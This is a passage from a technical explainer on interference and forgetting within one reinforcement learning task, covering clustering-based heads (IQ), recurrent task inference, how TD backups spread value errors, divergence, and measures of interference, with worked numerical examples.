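The method also keeps up to 100 of the highest-loss examples and trains on them alongside the new data. In one test, a network learned to recognise actors from six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* in their original order, with an annotator indicating which faces belonged to the same person. With ordinary training, accuracy improved at first but began to fall after the third episode. With the new method, accuracy kept improving and ended level with that of a network trained on the same faces in shuffled order.

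Another of their experiments comes closer to reinforcement learning. A small wheeled robot, steered by the network, learned to avoid collisions in a laboratory arena. After a collision on the left, the recent data would teach it to turn right, and it might forget what it had learned about turning left to avoid obstacles on the right. Collisions fell faster with the method than without it. The robot's actions determined its training data, as in a game, but a fixed rule using a laser sensor supplied the correct steering direction for each image. Missing task labels and self-generated data were therefore manageable, at least on this small scale, when the correct answers stayed fixed.

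The same rule would be less reliable with TD errors. A classifier's loss is low when its answers are right, but an agent's TD error can be low because it has not yet found any reward to predict. Kessler and colleagues observed that the TD error rises during training as the agent reaches episodes with higher returns, so a rising loss may accompany better play. Refreshing the target network also changes every target at once, which could produce a peak in the loss when the agent has not entered a new segment. The loss is therefore a poorer substitute for task labels in reinforcement learning, which is a better argument for a difference between the two fields than the absence of labels.

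### One game has one correct value function

A stronger objection is that an agent in a single game should not need labels at all. In a fully observed MDP, the current state contains everything relevant to the future, so a single optimal value function covers every room, and a label could not change any state's optimal value.

This is not true of every sequence of tasks. Kessler and colleagues studied tasks in which the same observation requires different actions. In one experiment, an agent had to hold a pendulum at +90° in one task and at −90° in the other, without seeing which task it was in. An agent with one policy and one replay buffer for both tasks learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, which was wrong for both. Better memory would not have helped, because no single policy could solve both tasks. Kessler and colleagues call this incompatibility "interference" and distinguish it from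 forgetting. Most of the other authors discussed here use the word differently.

They also produced the same conflict in supervised learning, using images that each contain two digits. The first task was to name the top-left digit, and the second was to name the bottom-right one. A network with one head forgot the first task almost completely, even with established methods against forgetting, while a network with separate heads could learn both.

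The Two-Room environment does not have this problem, because the room number makes every state unambiguous, and neither does a fully observed game. Task labels add no information about the correct values in these settings, but they may still help a network learn them. If separate heads improve performance on conflicting goals, then, they may be supplying information that the agent lacked, whereas in a fully observed game they are more likely to be reducing interference.

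Atari agents do not quite meet the condition of full observation, because they typically see only the last four screen images. If something that happened earlier matters but is no longer visible, the same images may require different actions. Some segments of a real game may therefore conflict in the way Kessler and colleagues describe, although this seems unlikely to explain an effect as widespread as the one in the Memento experiment.

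### Can an agent make its own labels?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' main agent had to infer which of the ten games it was playing. It used a set of simple statistical models, each of which gave the probability of every possible value for each pixel. The agent always kept one model blank. If the blank model explained recent screens better than the others did, the agent treated the game as new and created another model. Giving the agent the true labels instead improved its performance only modestly.

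Inferred task labels can work almost as well as true ones when the tasks are whole Atari games, which look very different from each other. Two stages of *Breakout* may differ by only a few bricks, so a model of individual pixels might well treat them as one task.

The game's score is a simpler source of labels. Fedus and colleagues chose it because it is easy to extract and often changes at a milestone, such as when the player collects an object or defeats an enemy. It also directly affects the TD error through the reward. But the score can change without the player entering a new kind of situation, and the player may enter a very different situation without scoring.

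Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Catastrophic Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, divided the states by similarity instead. Their method, IQ, adds three steps to DQN:

1. **Clustering.** The agent keeps k reference points, called centroids. It assigns each state it meets to the nearest one and stores the assignment in the replay buffer with the transition. It also updates the centroids as new states arrive, so the segments form during training.
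2. **Separate heads.** The network has shared early layers and one head per segment. Each transition trains the shared layers and the head for its own segment.
3. **Distillation.** Changes to the shared layers could still disturb the other heads, so the method penalises changes in their outputs relative to an earlier copy of the network. The weight on this penalty grows as the agent explores less, on the assumption that it then has more worth preserving.

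Zhang and colleagues tested IQ on four simple control problems with replay buffers of different sizes. The table gives the highest average return each agent reached during training, over five runs.

| Problem | Agent | 1 transition in buffer | 100 transitions | 50,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v0 | DQN | 106.0 | 185.4 | 200.0 |
| | IQ | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| CartPole-v1 | DQN | 188.4 | 421.5 | 497.7 |
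| | IQ | 489.3 | 498.5 | 500.0 |
| Acrobot | DQN | −222.1 | −89.2 | −85.4 |
| | IQ | −91.7 | −85.7 | −82.9 |
| Pendulum | DQN | −1165.3 | −375.2 | −134.9 |
| | IQ | −1018.1 | −209.1 | −140.0 |

IQ helps most when the buffer is tiny, and with a buffer of 50,000 transitions the best returns are almost equal. But best returns leave out some of the benefit, because they don't show whether performance lasts. On both CartPole problems, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DQN learned quickly even with the large buffer, but its performance then collapsed.

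For Atari games, the method passes each screen through a fixed random network that reduces it to 50 numbers, then clusters the results. With a buffer of a million transitions, it raised DQN's best score in *Breakout* from 80.9 to 97.4 and in *Pong* from 15.0 to 16.3, but lowered it in *Fishing Derby* from 9.7 to 7.5. The larger relative gain in *Breakout* is consistent with the error matrices of Fedus and colleagues, which showed much more interference in *Breakout* than in *Pong*. With Rainbow, the gain in *Breakout* was smaller, from 62.1 to 66.7.

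The improvement comes from distillation as well as the labels. Zhang and colleagues removed each component in turn on the control problems. Replacing the clusters with a random division of the states usually made performance worse, so sensible segments help. Removing distillation also hurt performance on almost every problem. An agent with distillation and only one head has no segments, and is only discouraged from changing its outputs too quickly. It still generally did better than plain DQN, and on Pendulum it did better than the full method.

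Clustering also generally worked better than dividing the states by score, though it did slightly worse on Pendulum. Score can be a poor label. In CartPole, the agent earns a point for every step the pole stays up, so the score only measures how long the agent has been playing, and the pole can be in the same position at any score.

Grouping states by similarity can also fail because the most harmful interference may occur between states that look alike but need different values, and clustering tends to give such states the same head. In the Two-Room environment, for example, the coordinates vary by up to 19 and the room number by only 1, so clustering the raw inputs would tend to separate left from right rather than room one from room two. Zhang and colleagues suggest scaling the inputs first, which would probably solve this case, but the right scaling is much less obvious for screen images.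 The number of segments is also fixed in advance. Three worked well for CartPole, and five were best for Acrobot.

### Inferring the task from recent history

In 3RL, a method from Caccia and colleagues, the agent instead never divides its experience into explicit segments. A recurrent network condenses recent states, actions and rewards into a summary z, and the networks that choose actions and estimate values receive z as an extra input. The agent also replays data from earlier tasks.

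Researchers tested 3RL, a recurrent agent, on sequences of 10 and 20 simulated robot tasks, such as reaching for, grasping and pushing objects. The agent trained on each task once, without a task label in its input, and the researchers measured its success across all of them. It could not identify the task from a single observation, so it had to infer the task from what happened over time. 3RL outperformed all the other continual learning methods tested, including those that received task labels. On the 20-task sequence, it was also the only method to match a version of itself trained on all the tasks at once. Giving 3RL the true task label did not improve its performance further.

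This is good evidence that an agent can identify a hidden task without explicit labels, but weaker evidence about forgetting within one game. In a fully observed game, the agent can already see where it is, so z would add little. The DQN agent in the Two-Room environment had a perfect label in its input and still forgot. Much of 3RL's protection against forgetting probably comes from replay, which Caccia and colleagues say agents without task labels most likely need in some form. They also found that the recurrent network did not improve performance on individual tasks.

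Recent work still treats task discovery as unsolved. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says progress has been limited because transitions between tasks are hard to recognise, especially in reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues list learning without given tasks as an open challenge, though they mention early work that detects changes statistically. *SPIRE* (2026), a method by which a robot infers its own situations, points to one reason this is hard: the agent's actions affect the evidence it receives. A method that detects changes in the data could therefore mistake a change in the agent's behaviour for a new task.

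*SPIRE* also distinguishes continued adaptation from the recovery of a familiar behaviour. An agent that forgets the first room in every episode but relearns it quickly might have a similar average score to one that remembers it.

Meinert and colleagues set ten goals for a continual learner and know of no published evaluation in which one agent meets them all. The first goal includes learning without external labels, though the agent may infer segments of its own. It also rules out resets to a starting position, because the end of an episode can signal when to consolidate knowledge or switch behaviour. Atari agents get this signal when each new episode returns them to the start of the game, but nothing marks the transitions that follow.

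### Separate heads still depend on each other

Even perfect labels would leave the segments of a game connected. In IQ, when a transition leads from one segment into another, the target for the first head is

r + γ max Q(s', a', ω(s')),

where ω(s') is the segment of the next state. The first head therefore learns from an estimate that the second head supplies. Suppose the best action in the next state is really worth 4 but the second head estimates it at 10. With no reward on the way and γ = 0.9, the first head trains towards 9 when the correct target is 3.6. It has forgotten nothing, and no update for the second segment has overwritten its weights, but it learns the wrong value anyway.

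## How does a Bellman backup carry an error from one part of the environment to another?

An error can pass through a training target even between heads with separate weights. Fedus and colleagues were referring to this when they wrote that the segments of a game generally "must transmit information" to each other. They did not test this effect, but it follows from the update rule.

### What one update does to errors elsewhere

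Suppose an agent trains on a transition from state u, which changes its weights by αδ(u)∇V(u). For a small step, the value at any other state v moves by approximately the inner product of this change with the gradient at v:

change in V(v) = αδ(u)K(v, u),

where K is the gradient kernel. The same formula describes a supervised network that predicts a number, with δ(u) as the difference between the correct answer and the prediction. What differs is the effect on the error at v.

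In supervised regression, the correct answer y(v) is fixed and the error is y(v) − V(v). Only the prediction can move, so the error changes by

−αδ(u)K(v, u).

In TD learning, the error is r + γV(v') − V(v), where v' is the state that follows v. The update at u may also have moved V(v'), so the error changes by

αδ(u)[γK(v', u) − K(v, u)].

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) derive this expression as a step in a longer calculation in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*. They define the TD error with the opposite sign, but this flips the sign of the error at both states, so the formula is unchanged.

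The table shows three cases with α = 0.1, δ(u) = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| K(v, u) | K(v', u) | Change in V(v) | Change in regression error at v | Change in TD error at v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.005 |

If the update affects v but not its successor, TD learning behaves exactly like regression. If it affects only the successor, the value at v stays the same but its target rises by 0.045. If the successor's value moved in the wrong direction, the error reaches the value at v only when the agent next trains on v and pulls that value towards the new target.

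When the update moves both states equally, it raises the value at v by 0.05 and the target by 0.045, so the error shrinks by only 0.005. With γ = 0.99, the reduction in error would be a hundredth of what regression achieves. Neighbouring states in a game often look alike, so this case is probably common. Generalisation between similar examples normally speeds up supervised learning, but here it moves the target along with the estimate and so reduces the error very little.

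The formula also shows why it is hard to protect one part of a game. A method could make K(v, u) zero for every v in the first room and every u in the second, so that training in the second room never changed a value in the first. The targets at the exit of the first room would still change, because they are computed from values in the second. To keep those targets constant, the method would have to stop the agent from updating its estimates in the second room, which would prevent it from learning that room.

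A target network only delays the extra term. When the algorithm refreshes the target network, all the changes that have built up at v' enter the target at once.

### A chain of four states

A small example shows the effect of backups separately from that of shared weights. An agent always moves from s1 to s2 to s3 to s4, and its only reward is 1 when it leaves s4, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the correct values of the four states are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The agent has learned all four and stores each in its own table entry, so training on one state normally leaves the other entries unchanged. Suppose, as a single exception, that unrelated training lowers V(s4) to 0.5.

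The TD error at s3 is now 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.45, although V(s3) is still correct. If the agent trains on s3 before it trains on s4, it will "correct" a value that was right. With full backups (α = 1) at s3, s2 and s1, in that order, the values become:

| State | Correct value | Value after the damage to s4 | Value after the backups | Remaining TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.3645 | 0 |
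| s2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0 |
| s3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| s4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The estimated values of all four states have now halved, but interference directly changed only one of them. The TD errors at s1, s2 and s3 are zero because each state's estimate agrees with the next state's. The only nonzero TD error is at s4, where the agent can compare its estimate with an actual reward.

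If the training data contain no transitions out of s4, even that sign disappears. V(s4) could then be any number x, and the values 0.9x, 0.81x and 0.729x for the states before it would satisfy every Bellman equation the agent can check. More generally, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that only the true value function satisfies the Bellman equation over all states and actions, but that infinitely many wrong ones can satisfy it exactly on finite data. They also find that the size of the Bellman error is only weakly related to the distance from the true values, even when the data cover everything, because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. A low TD error in the first room is therefore poor evidence that the agent still has the right values there.

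Repairing s4 does not immediately repair the earlier states. Suppose V(s4) returns to 1 and the agent then performs full backups in the order s1, s2, s3. In the first sweep, only s3 recovers, because s1 and s2 still copy from damaged successors. The second sweep repairs s2, and the third repairs s1. One sweep would be enough in the order s3, s2, s1, but an agent that learns as it plays visits the states from first to last. Smaller steps lengthen the delay. With α = 0.1 and the order s1, s2, s3, s3 needs 22 sweeps to recover 90% of its lost value, and s1 needs 52.

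A supervised network could learn the same four numbers as labels. If later training cut its prediction for s4 to 0.5, the labels for the other three states would still be 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9. Further training on those three would preserve their predictions, and training on s4 would correct its own. In the TD chain, training on the other three states would instead spread the error to them. This is the strongest reason to think that a given amount of interference does more harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

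This reason applies only to reinforcement learning methods that bootstrap. Monte Carlo learning instead trains each value towards the rewards the agent collected from that state to the end of the episode. In the chain, the target for s1 would then be 0.729 whatever the estimate at s4. These targets can still change when the agent's behaviour changes, but a wrong estimate elsewhere does not enter them directly.

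Backups also carry errors only from later states to earlier ones, so damage to V(s1) would never reach s4 through a target. In a game where the player cannot go back, forgetting the value of the first room would leave the targets in later rooms unchanged, though it might stop the agent from reaching them. *Montezuma's Revenge* lets the player return to earlier rooms, so errors there can in principle travel both ways. The usual backward direction fits the Memento explanation, which requires damage to earlier play. Estimates are usually least reliable in a newly discovered room, and backups at its entrance carry those estimates into the previous room.

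### How far a lasting error spreads

In the chain, one accident corrupted the value estimate for s4, and one backup could correct it. A neural network may also make an error that further training does not remove, for example where the correct value changes sharply between two states that look alike.

Penedones, Vincent and colleagues studied such errors in simple two-dimensional maps with walls in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018). They recorded 100 trajectories of an agent moving at random, then used either TD or Monte Carlo learning to train networks to estimate the value of each position. For comparison, they computed near-exact values by simulating 1,000 trajectories from every point on a grid.

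One map had two separate rooms, with a reward only in the lower one, so every value in the upper room should have been zero. Monte Carlo and TD both made errors beside the wall, where the correct value jumps. The Monte Carlo errors stayed in a narrow strip, but the TD errors spread well into the upper room, where the network overestimated the values. It appeared to underestimate values in the lower room. As in the Two-Room environment, no path joined the rooms, so the error must have crossed the wall through shared weights. Bellman backups then carried it from the wall to the rest of the room. Penedones and colleagues call this "leakage propagation".

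They also worked out how far such an error travels in an idealised case. The states are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and state 0 stands for a position beside the wall. From any other state, the agent moves one step away from the wall with probability p < 0.5 and one step towards it with probability q = 1 − p. From state 0 it can only move to state 1. There are no rewards, so every correct value is zero, but the network is stuck with the wrong value c at state 0. It could give every other state its correct value.

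Monte Carlo learning would set them to zero. TD learning stops changing the value at state s only when it equals the discounted average of its neighbours:

V(s) = γ[pV(s + 1) + qV(s − 1)].

The bounded solution is

V(s) = c·ρˢ, where ρ = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ).

The error thus shrinks by a constant factor ρ with each step from the wall. With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, ρ is about 0.73, and the error ten steps away is about 5% of its size at the wall. With γ = 0.99, ρ is about 0.96, and 64% of the error remains at that distance. As γ approaches 1, the whole region takes on nearly the same wrong value. Agents that play long games need a high γ because rewards may be far in the future, so they are the most exposed to this effect.

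Penedones and colleagues explain the result with a finding by Ollivier about processes that are statistically the same forwards and backwards, such as this one. For these processes, TD learning minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: the average squared error, with weight 1 − γ, and a measure of how much the error differs between consecutive states, with weight γ. When γ is close to 1, nearly all the weight is on the second quantity, which would be zero even if every value were wrong by the same amount.

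These experiments show that TD learning can spread a local error widely even when the network learns from one fixed dataset and the policy never changes. Because of those conditions, none of the experiments involved forgetting. But if interference from a later task kept a value wrong in the same way, the error should spread by the same mechanism.

### Why backups usually make errors smaller

An agent learns about distant rewards through the same mechanism. In the four-state chain, all values start at zero. When the agent first collects the reward, only V(s4) changes, and successive backups then carry the change back to V(s3), V(s2) and V(s1). Without those backups, a TD learner at s1 would never learn that the path leads to a reward. A method that blocked every change at the border between two rooms would therefore block corrections as well as errors.

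When values are stored in an exact table, repeated backups shrink the errors. Suppose no value is wrong by more than e. The target r + γV(s') uses the correct reward and discounts the next value by γ, so its average over the possible next states is wrong by at most γe. A full backup of every state therefore reduces the largest error to at most γe, a second reduces it to at most γ²e, and so on. The same bound holds when the backup takes the maximum over actions, as in DQN, because the maximum of several estimates is off by no more than the largest error among them.

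A Bellman backup can therefore make an individual value worse, as it did at s3, while reducing the largest error in the table. This reduction is guaranteed only if the agent backs up every state. In the damaged chain, training on s1, s2 and s3 alone repaired none of the errors. With γ = 0.99, each sweep is guaranteed to reduce the largest error by only 1%, so cutting it by 90% could take 230 sweeps.

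The situation changes if new errors keep arriving. A neural network can't usually match every target exactly, and an update for one state disturbs others. If each iteration adds a fresh error of up to β, the largest error after one iteration is at most β, after two at most β + γβ, and after t at most

β(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ).

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) derives a bound of this form for a method that repeatedly fits approximate values. If each iteration adds an error of up to β = 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the bound is 0.1 after one iteration, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three, and it approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, it approaches 10, a hundred times β.

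This is a worst case because it assumes that the fresh errors all push in the same direction. Random errors would partly cancel, but errors from interference may be less random, since an agent that spends a long time in one room will keep shifting its value estimates elsewhere in a similar way. In supervised regression with fixed labels, errors do not accumulate this way, because the targets do not depend on earlier fits.

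*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that TD learning converges when the value estimate is linear (a weighted sum of fixed features) and the agent follows a fixed policy, learning from states as often as that policy visits them. The final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. A footnote gives a tighter factor, which is 1/√(1 − γ²) for one-step TD learning. With γ = 0.99, the two factors are 100 and about 7.

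Both bounds average the squared error over states, weighted by how often the agent visits them, so the value estimates in a rarely visited room could be much less accurate than average. Penedones and colleagues also point out that the bounds limit how large the error can be but don't show that errors will spread. They use their chain to show that errors can spread.

DQN meets none of the proof's conditions. Its network is nonlinear, its replay buffer contains data from older policies, and its policy changes throughout training. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say their analysis does not cover an agent that chooses actions greedily from its changing estimates, unless its policy eventually stops changing.

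### When errors grow without limit

Outside those conditions, the values may never settle. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave the best-known example of TD learning that diverges, with estimates that grow without limit. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) reports that researchers have often used this example since to test off-policy methods, which learn about one policy from another policy's data.

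Two states that share a single weight w are enough to show how this happens. Let V(u) = w and V(u') = 2w. The agent always moves from u to u', and then the episode ends. There are no rewards, so both correct values are zero, which w = 0 gives. Suppose w starts at 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. At u, the TD error is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so the update raises w to 1.08. This raises V(u') by twice as much as V(u), so the target moves further away from V(u). Each further update at u multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200.

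The kernel formula gives the same result. Here K(u, u) = 1 and K(u', u) = 2, so the update changes its own TD error by αδ(0.9 × 2 − 1). This change has the same sign as δ, so the update increases the error it is meant to reduce. Regression with a small enough step cannot increase its own error this way, because its formula has no successor term.

Training at u' counteracts the growth, because the target there is zero and each update multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that follows its own path and updates both states equally often multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648 per episode, so the values shrink towards zero. If it makes seven updates at u for every one at u', the values grow again. In general, values can grow when an agent repeatedly uses a later state's value as a target but rarely updates that value from what happens next.

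Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that even linear estimates can diverge in this way when the training data do not follow the agent's own path. They explain that a backup reduces the error weighted by how often the policy visits each state, while fitting the estimates to the new targets reduces the error weighted by how often each state appears in the training data. Both steps help when the two weightings match, but when they differ, fitting may increase the error by more than the backup reduced it.

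They also constructed a nonlinear example in which learning diverges even with on-policy data. It has three states, no rewards and one parameter. As the parameter changes, the three values trace a spiral that moves further and further from the correct values. They called the example "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could diverge in the same way.

Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, describe divergence as the most common way in which deep Q-learning fails. They show how the three ingredients combine by writing the update for all the values at once:

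new Q = Q + αKD(target − Q),

where K is the matrix of kernel entries between all pairs of states and actions, and D contains the frequency of each pair in the replay buffer. K represents function approximation, D the data and the target bootstrapping. Because they multiply each other, a weakness in one can make another worse.

For linear estimates, Achiam and colleagues derive a condition under which every update is sure to bring the values closer to the correct ones. Besides a small enough step size, it requires for every pair i that

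(1 + γ) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |K(i, j)| D(j) ≤ (1 − γ) K(i, i) D(i).

If all pairs are equally common and γ = 0.99, the condition allows the kernel entries linking a pair to all the others to add up to at most about 0.5% of the pair's own entry. With γ = 0, when there is no bootstrapping, the limit is 100%. Achiam and colleagues call the condition "extremely restrictive", and it is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that violates it may still learn well. But it suggests that an amount of sharing between states that would be harmless in regression can be risky in TD learning.

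They also describe how divergence could start in practice. If some states and actions are missing from the data, a table would leave their values at their initial settings, which might be wrong. In a network that generalises strongly, training on other states changes those values. If they drift upwards, backups raise the values of the states that lead to them, and generalisation from those states pushes the missing values up again. An agent is in this position when it has stopped visiting a segment and its buffer no longer covers it. Divergence is a different failure from forgetting, but here both begin with an unintended change to a value for which the agent no longer has training data.

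### From a wrong value to a wrong action

A wrong value affects the agent's score only if it changes the agent's actions. This can happen when the error is larger than the gap in value between the best action and an alternative.

Suppose the agent in the four-state chain can also leave s1 through a side door for an immediate reward of 0.6. Continuing along the chain is worth 0.729, so it should ignore the door. Once backups have carried the error at s4 back to s1, the agent values continuing at only 0.3645 and takes the door. It still knows how to get through s2, s3 and s4, and its estimate for the door hasn't changed, but it chooses badly at s1 because of an error three steps later.

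*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a short proof of a bound by Singh and Yee on how costly such mistakes can be. If no value is wrong by more than ε, an agent that always takes the action that looks best loses at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

compared with perfect play. At each step, the agent may overrate the state after a bad action by ε and underrate the state after a good one by ε. This can hide a difference of up to 2γε, and in the worst case it happens at every step. The multiplier is 18 with γ = 0.9 and 198 with γ = 0.99. An agent will rarely do so badly, since that would require errors in just the wrong places along its whole path, but the bound shows that small value errors do not guarantee nearly optimal play.

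The choice of action also affects which errors reach earlier states, because DQN's target includes the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. Suppose the next state has two actions, with estimates of 5 and 4, and γ = 0.9. If interference lowers the first estimate by 3, the second becomes the maximum and the target falls by only 0.9. If it raises the first by 3, the target rises by 2.7. Lowering the second estimate by 3 has no effect, while raising it by 3 increases the target by 1.8. Upward errors therefore change the target more than downward ones, which is consistent with the unrealistically high values that Achiam and colleagues describe in diverging agents.

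Downward errors can last longer, however, because the agent stops collecting the experience that would correct them. In the example with the side door, the agent reaches s4 again only when it explores. If it continues along the chain in one episode out of 20 and makes full backups in the order it visits the states, its first such visit repairs s4, the next repairs s3, and the fourth restores the estimate at s1. That takes 80 episodes on average, during which it keeps choosing the worse option. Replay could shorten the delay if the buffer still contains a transition out of s4, since replaying it would repair the value of s4 without another visit.

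## How is interference measured inside one task, and what do the measurements show?

Researchers usually measure forgetting by comparing scores on an old task, but a single game has no separate old task. They could instead check the agent's value estimates on stored states, as they would check a classifier on stored images, but the correct values depend on the agent's policy, which changes during training.

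The game score is also a poor measure of interference. Liu and colleagues note that an update can damage value estimates without affecting the agent's play for some time, and that an agent may temporarily accept lower rewards to explore. The segment-by-segment matrices of Fedus and colleagues avoid both problems, but someone must first divide the game into segments, and Liu and colleagues add that this analysis cannot run while the agent is learning.

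*Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* proposes a more direct test. An update counts as interference if the agent's new policy earns less reward on average than its old one across many starting situations. Measuring this requires running many episodes before and after each update, which is slow in a simulator and usually impossible outside one. Three other measures instead use the network's gradients, TD errors or predictions.

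### How far does an update spread?

Bengio and colleagues measure gradient alignment, the inner product of the gradients at two states. For a squared-error loss, it equals

δ(u)δ(v)K(v, u),

where K is the gradient kernel. If the targets are fixed, a positive product means that training on u also reduces the error at v, and a negative one means that it increases the error there. Bengio and colleagues mostly report K alone, because the errors change constantly in reinforcement learning while K is more stable. K gives the size of the effect at v but not whether it helps or harms, although they call it "interference" in both cases.

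To compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning, the researchers turned image classification into a game, using two standard image collections, SVHN and CIFAR10. The agent first sees a small window at the centre of an image. At each step, it can move the window in one of four directions to reveal more of the image, or name one of ten classes. The episode ends when it names the right class or after 20 steps. They trained Double DQN agents on this game and ordinary classifiers with the same architecture on the full images. They varied the size of the network and used between 20 and 50,000 training images.

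They then compared alignment with the generalisation gap, which is how much better a network does on its training images than on new ones. Among classifiers, lower alignment went with a smaller gap, with a correlation above 0.9 across all runs. Among Double DQN agents with enough training images, lower alignment went with a larger gap. An agent whose updates hardly affect other states has mostly memorised its training data.

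Some of this difference may be unrelated to reinforcement learning, because a classifier chooses between categories while a value network predicts numbers. Bengio and colleagues also trained networks on two ordinary regression datasets. Across all those runs, the correlation was weakly negative, as it was for the agents.

Their Atari experiments make a better comparison because every network predicts values. After an update on one state in *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Asterix* or *Seaquest*, the researchers measured the change in TD loss at states up to 30 steps earlier or later. Some networks learned from an expert agent's recorded play, with targets that did not depend on the network being trained. These targets were the rewards the expert went on to collect, the expert's value estimates, or one-step targets that used those estimates for the next state. With all three, an update also tended to reduce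 the loss at nearby states, especially within ten steps.

With Q-learning, where the network supplies the next value itself, the benefit to nearby states was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. With two of the optimisers tested, it was slightly negative. One-step targets taken from the expert had almost the same effect as the expert's own estimates, so the form of the target probably matters less than whether the next value comes from a finished network or one that is still learning. A changing policy doesn't explain the small benefit, since the benefit was even smaller when Q-learning used the recorded play than when the agent generated its own data.

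An algorithm called TD(λ) allows a more direct test of bootstrapping. Its target is a weighted average of n-step targets, each of which adds up n actual rewards before using an estimate. The weight of the n-step target is

(1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, only the one-step target counts. With λ = 0.9, the one-step target has 10% of the weight, and targets with at least ten actual rewards have 39%. As λ approaches 1, the method approaches Monte Carlo learning, which does not bootstrap.

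Bengio and colleagues trained networks on the expert's play of *Ms. Pac-Man* with different values of λ. Raising λ, which reduces bootstrapping, made the gradients at neighbouring states more similar and made an update on one state help the others more. Because the data didn't change, this is good evidence that bootstrapping itself makes gradients less similar, though it comes from one game.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) similarly shows mathematically that TD learning encourages a network to fit abrupt changes in the value function early in training, which discourages generalisation. On tasks with frequent rewards, TD-trained networks generalised less between states than networks with random, untrained weights. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) likens the updates of such TD-trained agents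 to those of a lookup table. The resemblance is incomplete, because *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) found that in DQN agents with standard activation functions, the alignment between some states remained clearly different from zero.

### Can a network generalise too little and still forget?

These results seem to weaken Fedus and colleagues' case, because a network that behaved like a lookup table would not forget. If bootstrapping pushes networks toward that behavior, we might expect less interference in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

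But a TD network's updates can be harmful even when they do not spread far, because TD errors at neighbouring states often have opposite signs. K is usually positive for similar states, so with fixed targets an update at u moves the prediction at v toward its target if the two errors have the same sign and away from it if they have opposite signs.

Bengio and colleagues give an example with no rewards and γ = 1. If the value estimates along a path are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each is 1 below the next, so all five TD errors are +1. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors alternate between +1 and −1. Suppose an update at the first state raises all the estimates by 0.1 while the targets stay fixed. With the first set of estimates, all the errors shrink to 0.9. With the second, the three positive errors shrink to 0.9, but the two negative ones grow in magnitude to −1.1.

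A supervised learner can also have errors of opposite signs, but its labels are fixed, so the conflict may disappear as the network fits them. In TD learning, the changing targets can create new conflicts. Bengio and colleagues measured how much the sign of the TD error varied over five consecutive states in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Networks with both high alignment and highly variable signs performed much worse than the others. Alignment and sign variability had a correlation of 0.71. A much smaller learning rate reduced the damage but required many more updates.

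Bengio and colleagues suspect that these conflicts also cause the drift towards low alignment, because similar states with opposite errors pull the shared weights in different directions. When they measured how a single update changes the alignment, the effects were much more mixed in sign under TD learning than in regression. They say a full explanation is still missing.

A TD network can therefore share too little between states to learn efficiently, while much of what it does share is harmful. Small effects can also add up. If each update in the second room of a game lowers a value in the first room by 0.001, and the agent makes 5,000 updates there before it next trains on the first room, that value falls by 5. The Atari experiments would have missed this damage because they measured effects only within 30 steps of the updated state.

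### Measuring net harm

Liu and colleagues measure the harm directly. They take a sample of B stored transitions and calculate the TD error δᵢ of each one before and after an update that changes the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁:

interference = max((1/B) Σᵢ [δᵢ(θₜ₊₁)² − δᵢ(θₜ)²], 0).

Suppose the sample has two transitions. If an update reduces one error from 3 to 2 and raises the other from 1 to 2, the squared errors change by −5 and +3. The average change is −1, so the interference is 0, because only a net increase across the whole sample counts. If the second error rises to 3 instead, the squared errors change by −5 and +8, and the interference is their average, 1.5.

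Random rewards and transitions make individual TD errors noisy. Liu and colleagues argue that this matters little because the noise adds about the same amount to the squared errors before and after an update, so it mostly cancels.

The researchers tested the measure on Deep Q-iteration, a version of DQN that keeps its policy fixed for 100, 200 or 400 steps at a time, so that only the value estimates change. The tasks were CartPole and Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing a jointed arm upwards. They ran every combination of the three interval lengths, three replay buffer sizes and four layer widths (from 64 to 512 units) ten times with a target network and ten times without, for a total of 720 agents.

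For each agent, they averaged the interference within each interval, then took the mean of the worst 10% of intervals, because a few bad intervals can destabilise learning. They also measured how far the agent's performance after each interval fell below its best so far, and summarised these drops in the same way.

Among agents with a target network, more interference correlated strongly with larger drops in performance. Most agents without a target network were too unstable for the comparison to be very informative. Liu and colleagues write that an agent that is not learning well may have no knowledge to interfere with. They also found a correlation, with several outliers, in agents that first learned from recorded data and then continued training through their own play.

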